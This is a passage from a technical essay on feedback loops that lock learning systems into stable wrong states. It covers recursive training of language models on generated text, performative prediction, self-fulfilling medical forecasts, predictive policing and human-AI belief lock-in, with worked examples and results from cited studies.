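q_new = φ + (1 − φ) · σ · q.

If φ is 0.1 and σ is 0.8, the chain settles at q = 0.36, whether it starts with all the facts or none, and further retraining doesn't change the share of facts the model lacks.

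Le tested this with 2,000 invented people, each living in one of 50 cities. OPT-125m models that received 30% fresh text in each generation named the right city for 19% of the people, compared with 55% when all the text was fresh. The test counted the most probable city as the model's answer, so every lost fact produced a wrong answer rather than no answer.

Errors are more consistent when the facts change over time. In another experiment, each person had a 40% chance of moving between generations, and each new model started from its predecessor's weights. The models gave a former address for 21% of the people when 30% of the text was fresh, and for at most 3% when all of it was. These outdated answers repeat statements that used to be true, so they can agree with one another and with much of the training text. They fit the idea of a stable wrong state better than gibberish does, but only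 their overall share persists, while fresh text gradually corrects individual answers.

### When the learner's bias decides the end state

A theory of how human languages change provides a clear example of a wrong end state. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, studied *iterated learning*, in which each learner acquires a language from the previous learner's utterances. All the learners share a *prior*, the probability they assign to each language before hearing anything. Each learner updates this prior by Bayes' rule and then picks a language at random according to the updated probabilities, called the *posterior*. Griffiths and Kalish prove that as the chain grows, the probability that a new learner speaks a given language approaches that language's prior probability, regardless of how the chain began.

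The two languages in the simplest case could also be two rival claims about the world, A and B. Suppose B is true, but the learners' prior is 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B. Each learner hears one statement, which supports the speaker's belief 90% of the time and the rival claim 10%. The first statement comes from someone who believes B.

1. After a statement for A, the posterior probability of A is (0.8 × 0.9) / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1) = 0.973.
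2. After a statement for B, it is (0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.308.
3. The pupil of a B believer therefore adopts A with probability 0.1 × 0.973 + 0.9 × 0.308 = 0.374.
4. By the same reasoning, the pupil of an A believer adopts B with probability 0.094.
5. The chain settles when switches in the two directions balance, with A's share at 0.374 / (0.374 + 0.094) = 0.80.

The first learner has a 37% probability of believing the false claim, the second 57%, the fifth 77% and the tenth 80%. If A had been true, the tenth learner would also have had an 80% probability of believing A, so by then the chain carries almost no information about which claim is true.

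This happens because the prior is a fixed point of the process. If a teacher's belief follows the prior, then the teacher's belief and statement together follow the joint distribution that the pupil assumes. When the pupil samples a belief from the posterior given that statement, the pupil's belief and the statement follow the same joint distribution, so the pupil's belief also follows the prior.

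If each learner hears five statements instead of one, the first learner is right 97% of the time and A's share changes more slowly, but it still approaches 80%. The remaining distance halves about every 17 generations.

Beliefs in this chain keep changing from one learner to the next, and only their distribution is fixed. Griffiths and Kalish also consider learners who always choose the most probable hypothesis, for whom the end state depends on the quality of the evidence as well as on the prior. In the example, such learners believe the statement they hear, and the chain ends up evenly split. But if statements support the speaker's belief only 70% of the time, A has a posterior probability of 0.63 even after a statement for B, so every learner chooses A, whatever the previous one believed. This is a stable wrong fixed point in the strict sense. The chain reaches it from every starting state,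 whereas under majority voting the outcome depends on which answer leads at the start.

A chain of language models in which every generation restarts from the same pretrained weights has something like a shared prior, although language models aren't exact Bayesian learners. In Le's experiment with OPT-125m on Wikipedia text, such a chain kept 59% of its rare words after ten generations of training on generated text, when sampling alone should have left 33%. Le suggests that the pretrained weights probably restore the lost words. They would restore mistaken associations in the same way.

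But restarting may not stop the decline. *SIGMA* (2026) reports that the generated text narrowed mildly but steadily over 50 generations of restarts. The theorem also assumes that no learner sees independent evidence, which most real training data would supply.

### How general the danger is

Most studies of recursive retraining have trained models only on generated text, according to *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026). *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training* (Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) notes that the studies reporting model collapse have usually used small models. Nakamura and colleagues instead used OLMo-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. In each of three rounds, a model generated a billion tokens and then continued its pretraining on them. The model generated each passage either without a prompt or from the first 3 or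 64 tokens of a real document.

The table gives scores for two of these starting points. Natural Questions tests factual recall, and HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most plausible continuation of a passage. The average covers six benchmarks.

| Model | Generated text starts from | Average score | Natural Questions | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, before | – | 59.9 | 29.0 | 81.3 |
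| 7B, after three rounds | Nothing | 58.6 | 26.0 | 80.9 |
| 7B, after three rounds | 64 real tokens | 59.0 | 27.8 | 81.2 |
| 13B, before | – | 65.3 | 34.5 | 84.8 |
| 13B, after three rounds | Nothing | 63.6 | 33.0 | 83.3 |
| 13B, after three rounds | 64 real tokens | 63.6 | 32.0 | 83.8 |

The average fell in all six settings, by 0.9 to 2.2 points. Factual recall fell further than the ability to recognize a plausible continuation, except in one setting where the two fell equally. This gives some support to the idea that models lose facts before fluency.

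Training on a billion tokens of real text with the same settings raised the 7B model's average to 60.6 and left the 13B model's unchanged, so the generated text probably caused the decline. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that the decline is inherent to naive self-training, and that successful self-improvement depends on people designing a pipeline that brings in outside intelligence.

The consistent direction of the results makes chance an unlikely explanation, but each setting has only one reported result. The models remained almost as capable as before, and three rounds of retraining are too few to show whether the decline would continue, level off or end in broken text.

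When models train on a mix of original and generated data, the results depend heavily on the mixture. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a theoretical result that as little as 0.1% generated text can stop a model from improving with more data. It also cites a review that considers many catastrophic scenarios unrealistic. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) describes experiments by Gerstgrasser and colleagues in which keeping the original data and adding each generation's output to it prevented collapse in both language and image models. In the more realistic setting of continued pretraining, Minchev, Alexandrov and colleagues, in *Toward Evaluating Model Collapse in LLMs*, found that accuracy consistently dropped when the share of generated text was high. Realistic curation of that text reduced the drop but didn't remove it.

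Theorists disagree about whether a model can do this filtering itself. *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training* derives conditions under which a model can avoid collapse, even with no real data, by keeping only the outputs it is confident in. *How Recursive Training Collapses and What Can Be Done About It* proves that, in a simpler model based on normal distributions, collapse is unavoidable without outside intervention. Which result applies presumably depends on whether a model's confidence contains information about quality that the training text lacks.

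Selecting generated passages by how probable they are under the model has not helped in experiments so far. Nakamura and colleagues sorted passages into three groups this way, and none of the groups produced a model with a better average than the original 7B model. In Le's tests with OPT-125m, keeping the most probable passages made the decline much worse, while keeping a random half made no difference.

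## Predictions that produce the evidence for themselves

A learner can train on genuine observations and still confirm its own mistakes if people act on its predictions in ways that change what there is to observe.

Suppose 20% of patients with some disease survive without treatment and 60% survive with it. Because the treatment is burdensome, a hospital gives it only to patients whose predicted chance of survival is above 50%. The prediction model can't distinguish between the patients, so it gives them all the same forecast.

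- If the forecast is 20%, the hospital treats nobody, and 20% survive.
- If the forecast is 60%, the hospital treats everyone, and 60% survive.

Both forecasts are perfectly *calibrated*, meaning that the share of patients who survive equals the predicted chance. Retraining on the new records returns the same forecast in each case, so both are fixed points. But 40 more of every 100 patients die under the lower forecast than under the higher one.

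Past practice determines which of the two states the hospital reaches. If its doctors used to treat a share q of patients, the old records show a survival rate of 0.2 + 0.4q. With q at 80%, the first forecast is 52%, so the hospital starts treating everyone and the forecast rises to 60%. With q at 70%, the first forecast is 48%, so the hospital stops treating anyone and the forecast falls to 20%. Both states are stable. If a lucky month raises the lower forecast to 30%, the hospital still treats nobody, and later records bring the forecast back down.

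The forecast of 20% correctly predicts what will happen in this hospital, so it is not false in the way that calling a wolf a husky is. The mistake is to read it as a fact about the disease and conclude that these patients are beyond help. The deaths are real, but they depend on the forecast, so they are not an external signal. Records of who received treatment could expose the mistake, but once the old cases drop out of the training data, no treated patients are left for comparison.

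### Stable and optimal predictions

A prediction is *performative* if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that estimates a borrower's risk of default as high, charges a high interest rate as a result, and so makes default more likely.

D(θ) is the distribution of data that results when people use a model with parameters θ, and ℓ(Z; θ) is the model's loss on a data point Z. A model can then be the best available in two ways.

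- A model θₛ is *performatively stable* if it has the lowest expected loss on the data that its own use produces: θₛ = argmin over θ of E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θₛ). The comparison holds the data fixed.
- A model θₒ is *performatively optimal* if no other model would have a lower expected loss on the data that its own use would produce: θₒ = argmin over θ of E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ). Here the data change with the model.

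Stable models, the fixed points of retraining, need not be optimal, as Perdomo and colleagues show with a biased coin. The coin carries a mark X, which is +1 or −1. The model predicts heads with probability 1/2 + θX, and the coin lands heads with probability 1/2 + μX + εθX, so ε measures how strongly the prediction affects the toss. The stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε), and the optimal one has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε).

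With μ and ε both at 0.2, the stable model predicts a 75% chance of heads for coins marked +1, and 75% of them land heads. The optimal model predicts 83%, but only 77% land heads. Its average squared error is still lower, 0.183 against 0.188, because its exaggerated prediction makes the tosses less random.

An optimal model may not benefit anyone either, because "optimal" refers only to the chosen loss. In the hospital, a calibrated forecast p has an expected squared error of p(1 − p), which is 0.16 for a forecast of 20% and 0.24 for one of 60%. The harmful forecast of 20% is the performative optimum because survival is easier to predict when most patients die. If the loss counted deaths instead of prediction errors, every forecast above 50% would be optimal.

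This limits what a better optimizer can do. In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) point out that stable models can be far from optimal, and they give conditions under which one can minimize the performative risk directly. Doing so would improve the predictions in the coin example, but in the hospital example it would select the 20% forecast unless the loss included patients' survival.

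### When retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues also prove when repeated retraining converges. At each round, a new model minimizes the expected loss on the data that the previous model produced. The result depends on three constants:

- ε, the most that the data distribution can move for each unit of change in the parameters. They measure the movement by earth mover's distance, which is the least average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other.
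- β, the most that the gradient of the loss can change for each unit of change in the parameters or the data.
- γ, the least curvature of the loss, which is large when every departure from the best parameters is costly.

If ε < γ/β, each round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ, which is less than 1. Retraining then converges to a unique stable point from any starting model. In the coin example, θ goes from 0 to 0.2, 0.24 and 0.248, approaching 0.25. Without the condition, retraining may never converge.

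For a forecast of a single average under squared error, β and γ are equal, so the condition is that outcomes must change less than the forecast does. The hospital violates this condition, because raising the forecast from 50% to 51% raises the survival rate by 40 percentage points. The theorem therefore doesn't apply, so there can be two stable points.

Under the opposite treatment rule, no forecast matches the survival rate it produces. Suppose the hospital treats only patients with a forecast of 50% or less. A forecast of 20% leads to treatment and a survival rate of 60%. Retraining on those records raises the forecast to 60%, which leads to no treatment and a survival rate of 20%. If the model is always retrained on the latest records, its forecast alternates between 20% and 60% indefinitely.

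### Self-referential models in economics

Economists studied this structure long before machine learning researchers did. In *Convergence of Least Squares Learning Mechanisms in Self-Referential Linear Stochastic Models*, Marcet and Sargent (1989) call a model self-referential if people's beliefs about the law governing the economy influence the actual law. Their use of the term is narrower than in machine learning, because the beliefs have to act through the economy. If people believe the law is β, the actual law becomes T(β). A fixed point, where T(β) = β, is a *rational expectations equilibrium*.

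In the market model in QuantEcon's *Least Squares Learning in Self-Referential Models*, the average price is a + bβ when producers forecast a price of β. With a = 1 and b = 0.6, the fixed point is 2.5. A forecast of 1 produces an average price of 1.6, and a forecast of 4 produces 3.4, so in both cases the average price is closer to 2.5 than the forecast was.

Marcet and Sargent assume that people update their beliefs by least squares, which in this market means averaging all past prices. Each new price then changes the forecast less than the one before. Under certain conditions, they show, the long-run path of beliefs follows the differential equation

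dβ/dt = T(β) − β.

Beliefs can settle only at a fixed point that is stable under this equation. In the market, stability requires b to be less than 1.

Whether forecasts converge can depend on how much past data people use. Suppose that a is 10 and b is −1.5, with b negative because producers who expect a high price bring more to market. The fixed point is 4. If producers forecast each price from the latest one alone, then without random shocks an initial forecast of 5 is followed by prices of 2.5, 6.25 and 0.625, with growing swings. If they average all past prices instead, the forecast converges to 4. Similarly, Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, find that retraining models on data from earlier deployments as well as the latest one leads to a stable point in a broader class of problems, though it doesn't make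 that point a better one.

A self-fulfilling prediction is an error only when it hides a fact that doesn't depend on the prediction. In the hospital, the effect of the treatment is such a fact, and the harmful fixed point hides it. In the market, no correct price exists apart from what producers expect, so an expectation that brings about the price it predicts is correct.

### Accurate models that harm patients

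Prediction models in medicine are usually judged by their accuracy. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) examines whether accuracy is still good evidence for a model once doctors act on its predictions.

Their main example is a cancer centre that wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer patients. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour grows, and it treats only the patients with good prospects, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withholds treatment from the patients it would help more.

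The paper measures accuracy by the *AUC*, the probability that a randomly chosen survivor had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting half. This measure can mislead. Suppose, for example, that the centre has 100 patients with each type of tumour and treats those with a forecast above 55%.

| | Survive, slow-growing tumours | Survive, fast-growing tumours | Overall survival | AUC |
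|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before, everyone treated | 60 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 55% | 0.55 |
| After, only slow-growing tumours treated | 60 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 40% | 0.71 |

The model looks much better after deployment because 30 more patients died, all in the group with the worse forecast. Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model *self-fulfilling* if its AUC stays the same or rises once doctors use it, and *harmful* if some group of patients fares worse than before. In simulations without extreme treatment effects, they find models that are both, and the AUC of some rises by more than 0.1.

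A model's AUC can fall because treatment is working. If a hospital used to treat nobody and now treats the patients at highest risk, successful treatment brings their outcomes closer to other patients' and makes the model less accurate. Someone who watched only the AUC might withdraw a policy that was saving lives. In the paper's simple setting, the direction of the change can show whether the new policy helps or harms patients, but only if the old policy is known. If doctors used to treat everyone and now treat only patients with good prospects, a rise in AUC means harm and a fall means benefit. If they used to treat nobody and now treat only patients with good prospects, the reverse is true.

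In the cancer example, poor calibration is an early warning of harm. The model predicted a survival rate of 50% for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 20% of them now survive. The usual response to such a gap is to retrain the model. The new model predicts 20%, the centre's decisions stay the same, and the forecasts are perfectly calibrated from then on. Retraining therefore removes the warning while the harm continues. Relatedly, Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated both on the historical data and after deployment has changed no treatment decision that affects outcomes.

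These results come from mathematics and simulation, not from documented harm in a hospital. The formal setting is also simple, with one yes-or-no characteristic per patient and a historical policy of treating either everyone or no one. The conditions for such harm do exist in practice, since doctors already use prognostic scores for small-cell lung cancer to avoid treating patients with poor prospects.

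A harmful state of this kind can also persist after the facts that justified it have changed. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical rule that denies ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body, to patients with less than a 10% chance of survival. If the machines improve, some of those patients could benefit, but the hospital would never find out because the rule prevents it from treating them with ECMO.

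The affected cases are hard to learn from afterwards. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes prophecies that change the outcome from those that change only how it comes about. When doctors withhold treatment, a patient who would have died anyway and a patient whom treatment would have saved both die, and their records look the same. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* proposes giving less weight to outcomes that earlier decisions have influenced, and looking for patients who received treatment despite a poor forecast. If every doctor withholds treatment after a poor forecast, there are no such patients, and reweighting the data cannot show what treatment could have done.

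Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a randomized trial in which some caregivers have access to the model and others don't. Comparing patient outcomes between the two groups shows the effect of using the model, which accuracy scores don't measure.

### Patrols and crime records

Police records have a similar weakness, because officers find crimes only where they go. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models a city with two districts and one officer. Each day, the officer goes to one of the districts, with a probability equal to that district's share of recorded crimes. If the officer finds a crime there, that district's count rises by one.

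Even if both districts have the same crime rate, the patrols settle at a random split rather than half and half. The distribution of that split depends only on the initial records. If each district starts with one recorded crime, every split is equally likely, including one that sends nearly all patrols to one district.

If the crime rates differ even slightly, the share of patrols sent to the higher-crime district in the model approaches 100% with probability one. With rates of 10% and 11%, for example, the second district eventually gets nearly all the patrols, although a split in proportion to crime would give it 52%.

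Reaching that limit can take an extremely long time. Suppose that each district starts with 100 recorded crimes and follows its average growth. The second district will have twice as many records as the first only after nearly three million patrols, which add about 300,000 crimes to the records. The process is much faster when the rates differ more or when old records expire. Ensign and colleagues simulated two Oakland districts with estimated drug offences of 3.69 and 2.82 a day. The districts started with 609 and 379 past incidents, and each record had a 1% chance of being deleted each day. The district with more offences should have received 57% of patrols, but the simulations converged on giving it 100%.

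Reports from residents reduce the problem because they arrive whether or not an officer is present. If the two districts have crime rates of 10% and 30%, and reports and patrol discoveries have equal weight, the paper's formula gives the quieter district 18% of patrols. That is still less than its 25% share of the crime, but it no longer shrinks toward zero.

Ensign and colleagues correct for unequal patrols by discarding some records of the crimes officers discover. If one of two districts gets 90% of patrols, the system discards 90% of the crimes officers discover there and 10% of those they discover in the other. In simulations with this correction, patrols converged to the true proportions of crime. When the researchers applied the same correction to PredPol, a commercial system, its simulated predictions fluctuated around the right ratio instead of varying wildly between runs.

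The correction relies on the generous assumption that officers and residents record crime at its true rate in every district. If officers are more likely to record an offence in one district than in another, balancing the number of patrols won't remove that bias. The correction also needs some patrols in every district, because reweighting can't recover crimes from a place that officers never visit.

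### Beliefs about what is never tried

Game theorists have a name for a state in which everything people see agrees with what they believe, but they are wrong about things they never see. In a *self-confirming equilibrium*, as Fudenberg and Levine (1993), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, define it, two conditions hold:

- Each player's strategy is the best response to that player's beliefs about how the others will play.
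- Those beliefs are correct in every situation that arises when the players follow their strategies.

Beliefs about situations that never arise can be false. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to what the others would actually do, so a false belief about an untried move cannot keep a player using a worse strategy.

The hospital fits the definition if we treat nature as the other player. Its doctors believe that 20% of patients survive with or without the treatment, so they withhold it to spare patients the side effects. Each month's records confirm their belief about untreated patients. Their belief about treated patients is wrong by 40 percentage points, but the hospital has no data that would correct it because it treats no one.

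The opposite error corrects itself. If the treatment were useless and the doctors believed that it raised survival to 60%, they would give it to everyone and soon see that only 20% survived. Similarly, Fudenberg and Levine (2008) argue in *Self-confirming Equilibrium and the Lucas Critique* that a policy maker who adopts a new policy because of a mistaken belief produces evidence against that belief. But when a mistaken belief keeps people from trying something, they get no such evidence and may never escape a bad equilibrium unless they experiment enough.

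In the hospital, a modest experiment would be enough to reveal the treatment's effect. If the doctors chose 50 patients at random for treatment, about 30 would survive, compared with about 10 of 50 untreated patients. But nothing in the hospital's own records gives the doctors a reason to run this experiment. Exploration inside a training algorithm is different, because it varies the model's answers without necessarily bringing in new outcomes from the world.

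### Beliefs that pass between people and language models

Language models learn from what people write, and people increasingly learn from them. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes that this exchange will eventually lead whole populations to settle on false beliefs that contrary evidence can hardly change. The paper offers a mathematical model, a simulation and an analysis of real conversations.

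In the mathematical model, N − 1 users and one language model estimate an unknown number. At every step, each user makes a new noisy measurement and consults the language model, which combines all the users' beliefs. The users treat its answer as independent evidence, although it is partly based on their own earlier beliefs, so they count the same evidence again.

Let λ₁ be the weight the language model gives to each user's belief, and λ₂ the weight each user gives to the language model. If each of the N − 1 users holds one unit of confidence, the language model receives (N − 1)λ₁ units, and two steps later each user gets back (N − 1)λ₁λ₂. When this product is above 1, the returned confidence grows exponentially, while new measurements add confidence only at a steady rate. The earliest evidence then outweighs everything that comes later, and the group becomes certain of a false value. When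 the product is 1 or less, beliefs converge to the truth.

Qiu and colleagues consider the condition weak because, with 100 users, it holds whenever both weights exceed 0.1. This assumes that the language model adds up its users' confidence. If it averaged their beliefs instead, with λ₁ = 1/(N − 1), lock-in would require λ₂ to exceed 1, so each user would have to trust the language model's beliefs more than their own. The researchers note that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows.

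The theorem also doesn't show that the group ends up far from the truth. The measurement errors in the model are independent, so with many users they mostly cancel even in the first few steps. The danger would be greater if many users started with the same misconception, because averaging would preserve it, just as a large training batch preserves coherent errors.

The simulation uses GPT-4.1-Nano, a small language model, to play 100 people and an authority they consult. The authority sees everyone's opinion and broadcasts a summary, and the simulated people revise their views according to an assigned level of trust. The topics are four contested claims from a Reddit debating forum, including one about whether population decline is good for future generations. Another model scores each opinion from 0 to 1. On all four topics, opinions converged near 0.1 or 0.9. On one topic, opinions were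 divided at first, with an average of about 0.5, and ended near 0.9 after 200 rounds.

These runs show convergence, but they don't show convergence on a false belief, because none of the four claims has an agreed answer. No new evidence arrived during the discussion, and Qiu and colleagues want future simulations to include it. The same small model played every part, so its own biases may have caused some of the drift towards one side.

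Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations with ChatGPT models over about a year. They extracted the concepts in users' messages, arranged them in a hierarchy, and measured diversity by how far apart two randomly chosen concepts tend to lie. They were mainly interested in concepts related to morality, politics or religion. They reasoned that if the loop exists, diversity should decline over time, and the trend should turn downwards when a model trained on newer human data replaces an older one.

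| Test, on moral, political and religious concepts | Result on the main measure |
|---|---|
| Trend over time among GPT-4 users | Diversity fell |
| Trend over time among GPT-3.5 users | Diversity rose |
| Change in trend at three model updates | Downward at all three |
| Change within individual heavy users after updates | Downward, but not significant (p = 0.07) |

The downward turns at the updates are the best evidence for the hypothesis, but one of them reversed direction under a different measure of diversity. All six variants of the analysis of individual users pointed downwards, but only two were statistically significant. Qiu and colleagues write that they aren't certain why the drops occur. A new model might change what people use it for without passing any beliefs back to them. The range of topics in people's messages is also only an indirect measure of their beliefs, and it doesn't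 show whether those beliefs are true.

Later work has not settled the question. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) reports that no one has yet studied the full loop, in which people's increasingly similar output becomes training data for the systems that made it similar. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) tests a remedy for double counting in a simulation. In each of three rounds, a language model receives one AI report and up to three human repetitions that add no new evidence. More repetitions follow when the model is confident. Training the models to account for where a report came from reduced the resulting errors by 65% to 77% for Qwen and 79% to 91% for Phi. Because the human repetitions were simulated, the experiment supports the proposed mechanism but does not show how common it is among people.

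There is also some evidence that people can slow such a loop. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites an experiment in which networks of participants revised one another's stories. The networks of language models lost diversity, while those that included people kept a better balance between creativity and diversity. The paper's own study covers only groups of language models, in which earlier choices become recommendations for later ones.

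## What the remedies for collapse do to wrong answers

A remedy can stop a model from giving every input the same output without correcting its mistakes. The image classifier that Arazo and colleagues trained still got more than half of its test images wrong after they added a penalty for assigning every image to one class. Such a remedy can also hide a failure, because varied wrong answers look normal, while anyone who reads the outputs can spot a model that answers "1" to every question.

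### How strong exploration has to be

*Exploration* is any term in the reward or the loss that keeps a model's answers to a question spread over several possibilities. Hwang and Hwang analyse a simple form that pulls n possible answers towards an even split with strength c. Under the agreement reward from the first section, the probability of answer k then changes at the rate

p(k) · (p(k) − S) + c · (1/n − p(k)),

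where S is again the sum of the squared probabilities. The first part makes leading answers grow, and the second pulls every answer towards 1/n.

Near an even split, S is almost exactly 1/n. If one answer is ahead by a small amount δ, the first part adds about δ/n to the lead and the second removes cδ. The lead disappears only if c is above 1/n, which is 0.10 for ten answers.

For a larger lead, suppose that one answer has probability M and the others share the rest equally. Setting the rate to zero gives the strength that exactly holds the leader in place:

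c = n/(n − 1) · M(1 − M).

Stronger exploration makes the leader shrink, and weaker exploration lets it grow. For ten answers, the formula gives these values.

| Leader's probability | Strength that holds it in place |
|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.14 |
| 0.30 | 0.23 |
| 0.50 | 0.28 |
| 0.70 | 0.23 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 |

The required strength peaks at n/(4(n − 1)), or about 0.28 for ten answers, when the leader has half the probability. The boundaries 1/n and n/(4(n − 1)) generalize the two thresholds given earlier for three answers and separate the same three regimes. With ten answers, one answer almost always comes to dominate if the strength is below 0.10, and every start ends in the even split if it is above 0.28. Between those values, the outcome depends on the start.

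An answer that starts at 0.30 takes over unless c is above about 0.23. If c is 0.25, the answer shrinks instead. The smaller it gets, the less exploration is needed to shrink it further, so it keeps shrinking until all ten answers are equal.

The same strength of exploration can't undo a commitment. With c at 0.25, an answer that starts at 0.95 shrinks only to 0.66, where the strength required to hold it down has risen to 0.25. Releasing the answer requires c above 0.28, because exploration must push it past one half, where holding it down is hardest. Prevention can succeed with a lower c if it starts early.

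Exploration above the upper boundary causes another form of collapse, because every question ends in an even split over its possible answers and the output no longer depends on the question. Hwang and Hwang prove that output independent of the question is the only possible end state for a sufficiently flexible network trained on the agreement reward. A useful exploration strength must therefore lie in the middle regime or below it, where one answer can still dominate.

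The boundaries also depend on the reward. For ten answers and groups of 16 samples, they are 0.09 and 0.24 with an agreement reward computed from the group, but 0.36 and 0.77 with a majority-vote reward. Someone who tunes exploration for one reward and then switches to the other could easily end up in a different regime.

### Why exploration can't pick the right answer

Exploration that treats all answers alike preserves the order of their probabilities. If two answers ever had the same probability, the equation would change both in the same way, forwards and backwards in time, so they would always have been equal. Two answers that start with different probabilities therefore can't become equal, so neither can overtake the other.

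In the earlier counting problem, exploration can keep the correct answer, 72, in the samples, but the wrong answer, 36, remains more probable however strong the exploration is. As exploration gets stronger, both probabilities approach 1/n.

This result covers the average behaviour of a single question. Random sampling and training on other questions can both change the order. When Hwang and Hwang trained a small Qwen model on 64 multiple-choice questions, it mostly committed to the same letter for all of them, and the leading letter switched on some questions during training. Such switches have no systematic connection to the correct answer.

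In this analysis, a higher sampling temperature during training changes how fast the model commits to an answer but not whether it does, even though it looks like exploration. A KL penalty does resist commitment, but it pulls the model towards its original answers, and the wrong answer is already the most common of those.

### The test on MATH-500

Hwang and Hwang also tested exploration with free-form answers, using Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and 128 problems from MATH-500. They used the correct answers to choose the problems so that the original model's most frequent answer was wrong on half of them. At each step, the model wrote eight solutions to each of 16 problems and received majority-vote rewards.

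The exploration method here was a bonus for rare answers. If N of the eight samples share an answer, each of them gets an extra reward of b · log(8/N). If seven samples agree and one differs, each of the seven receives 1 + b · log(8/7) and the odd one receives b · log 8. The odd one gets more if b · log 7 exceeds 1, so b must be above 0.514 to weaken near-unanimous agreement.

The threshold also depends on where the algorithm adds the bonus. Many training algorithms divide the rewards by their standard deviation within the group. With seven rewards of 1 and one of 0, the standard deviation is 0.33, so the division widens the gap between the two reward values from 1 to about 3. A bonus added after the division has to overcome this larger gap, which raises the threshold for a committed model to 1.55.

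At b = 0.6, adding the bonus before the division prevented nearly all commitment. After 200 steps, commitment had occurred on at most 1.9% of the eligible problems in each of six runs. With the same bonus added after the division, the figure was 62% to 77%, about the same as with no bonus.

The next table shows how this affected accuracy. *Pass@1* is the accuracy of a single sample, and *pass@32* is the share of problems with at least one correct answer in 32 samples. For the last column, a separate model graded the reasoning in 32 samples and picked one.

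| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@32 | Accuracy of the sample picked by the grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 35.4% | – | 60.3% |
| Trained without the bonus | 48.1% | 56.1% | 52.6% |
| Trained with the bonus | 36.5% | 71.0% | 56.9% |

The researchers chose these problems so that a model that always gave the original model's most frequent answer would score about 50%. Training without the bonus brought the model close to that score. The bonus kept many more correct answers available, but it also prevented almost all of the gain in pass@1.

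On this small set, the grader did best with samples from the untrained model, so anyone with such a grader would have done better without training. The comparison covers one kind of model and 200 steps. Majority voting also didn't improve the accuracy of the most frequent answer here, although it has elsewhere.

Even when exploration can't correct a mistake, it leaves enough disagreement among the samples to show that the model is uncertain. With the bonus, the most frequent answer made up only 56% to 67% of the samples. Most other remedies don't preserve this disagreement.

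### Resets

A reset restores some or all of the model's original parameters. *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses resets as a safeguard against collapse. Its method, SAR, tracks a moving average of prediction entropy and resets the model when this average falls below a small threshold, because a collapsed model's predictions have very low entropy.

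A model with confident, varied and wrong predictions and a good model both also have low entropy. The trigger can't distinguish between them, and it may miss a consistent mistake if the model's average entropy stays above the threshold.

SAR is designed to prevent collapse before a reset is necessary. It skips high-entropy images, some of which produce large, harmful updates, but it keeps confident mistakes. Press and colleagues set the cutoff at 0.4 times the natural logarithm of the number of classes, which is 0.44 for three classes. With that cutoff, the model would skip a husky that it labels "wolf" with probability 0.55 but train on one that it labels "wolf" with probability 0.98.

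Press and colleagues showed that a much cruder reset works well. Their method, RDumb, trains with the same loss as ETA but restores the original weights every 1,000 steps, regardless of the model's state. On the medium-difficulty streams, where ETA without resets had collapsed, RDumb averaged 38.9% accuracy, more than twice that of the unadapted model. At 64 images per step, it reset about 117 times in each stream of 7.5 million images.

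Frequent resets prevent errors that take longer than 1,000 steps to build up. They don't correct errors in the original weights, because every reset returns the model to the same starting point and usually to the same basin of attraction. For the network that came to label nearly every foggy photograph "geyser", a reset would restore the original accuracy of 25.5%. That is a large improvement, but the remaining errors are easier to overlook than the same label on nearly every photograph.

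A reset can lead to a different outcome if the images have changed, because the basin depends on the training data as well as the weights. For example, a classifier that swaps wolves and huskies in snowy photographs may do well if it is reset after the snow melts. The reset lets it learn again from the new photographs but gives it no information about the old mistake.

A gentler alternative to the reset is to penalize the model for moving away from its original weights. EATA, which adds such a penalty to ETA, reached 35.4% on the medium streams with one standard network. With a vision transformer it reached 38.5%, compared with 42.0% for the same transformer without adaptation. The penalty prevented a breakdown but left the transformer slightly worse than if it had not adapted, a difference that would be very hard to notice without labels.

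### Balanced classes

Other methods change the loss so that a constant output is no longer attractive. CAMA, the method of Kang and Guo, minimizes

average entropy + λ · KL(average prediction ‖ reference),

where λ sets the strength of the second term. The reference is an estimate of how common each class is, and it gives every class some probability. If the model labels every photograph "cat", the average prediction differs greatly from the reference, and the second term becomes large.

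Kang and Guo report that CAMA prevented every collapse they had observed under entropy minimization. It also had the highest accuracy in 20 of the 21 model-benchmark combinations they tested.

Some of that improvement comes from real corrections. If a model uses one class far too often, the second term tends to change the least certain predictions in that class, which are often wrong. A better estimate of the class totals could reduce errors like the labelling of 25.5% of photographs as "geyser".

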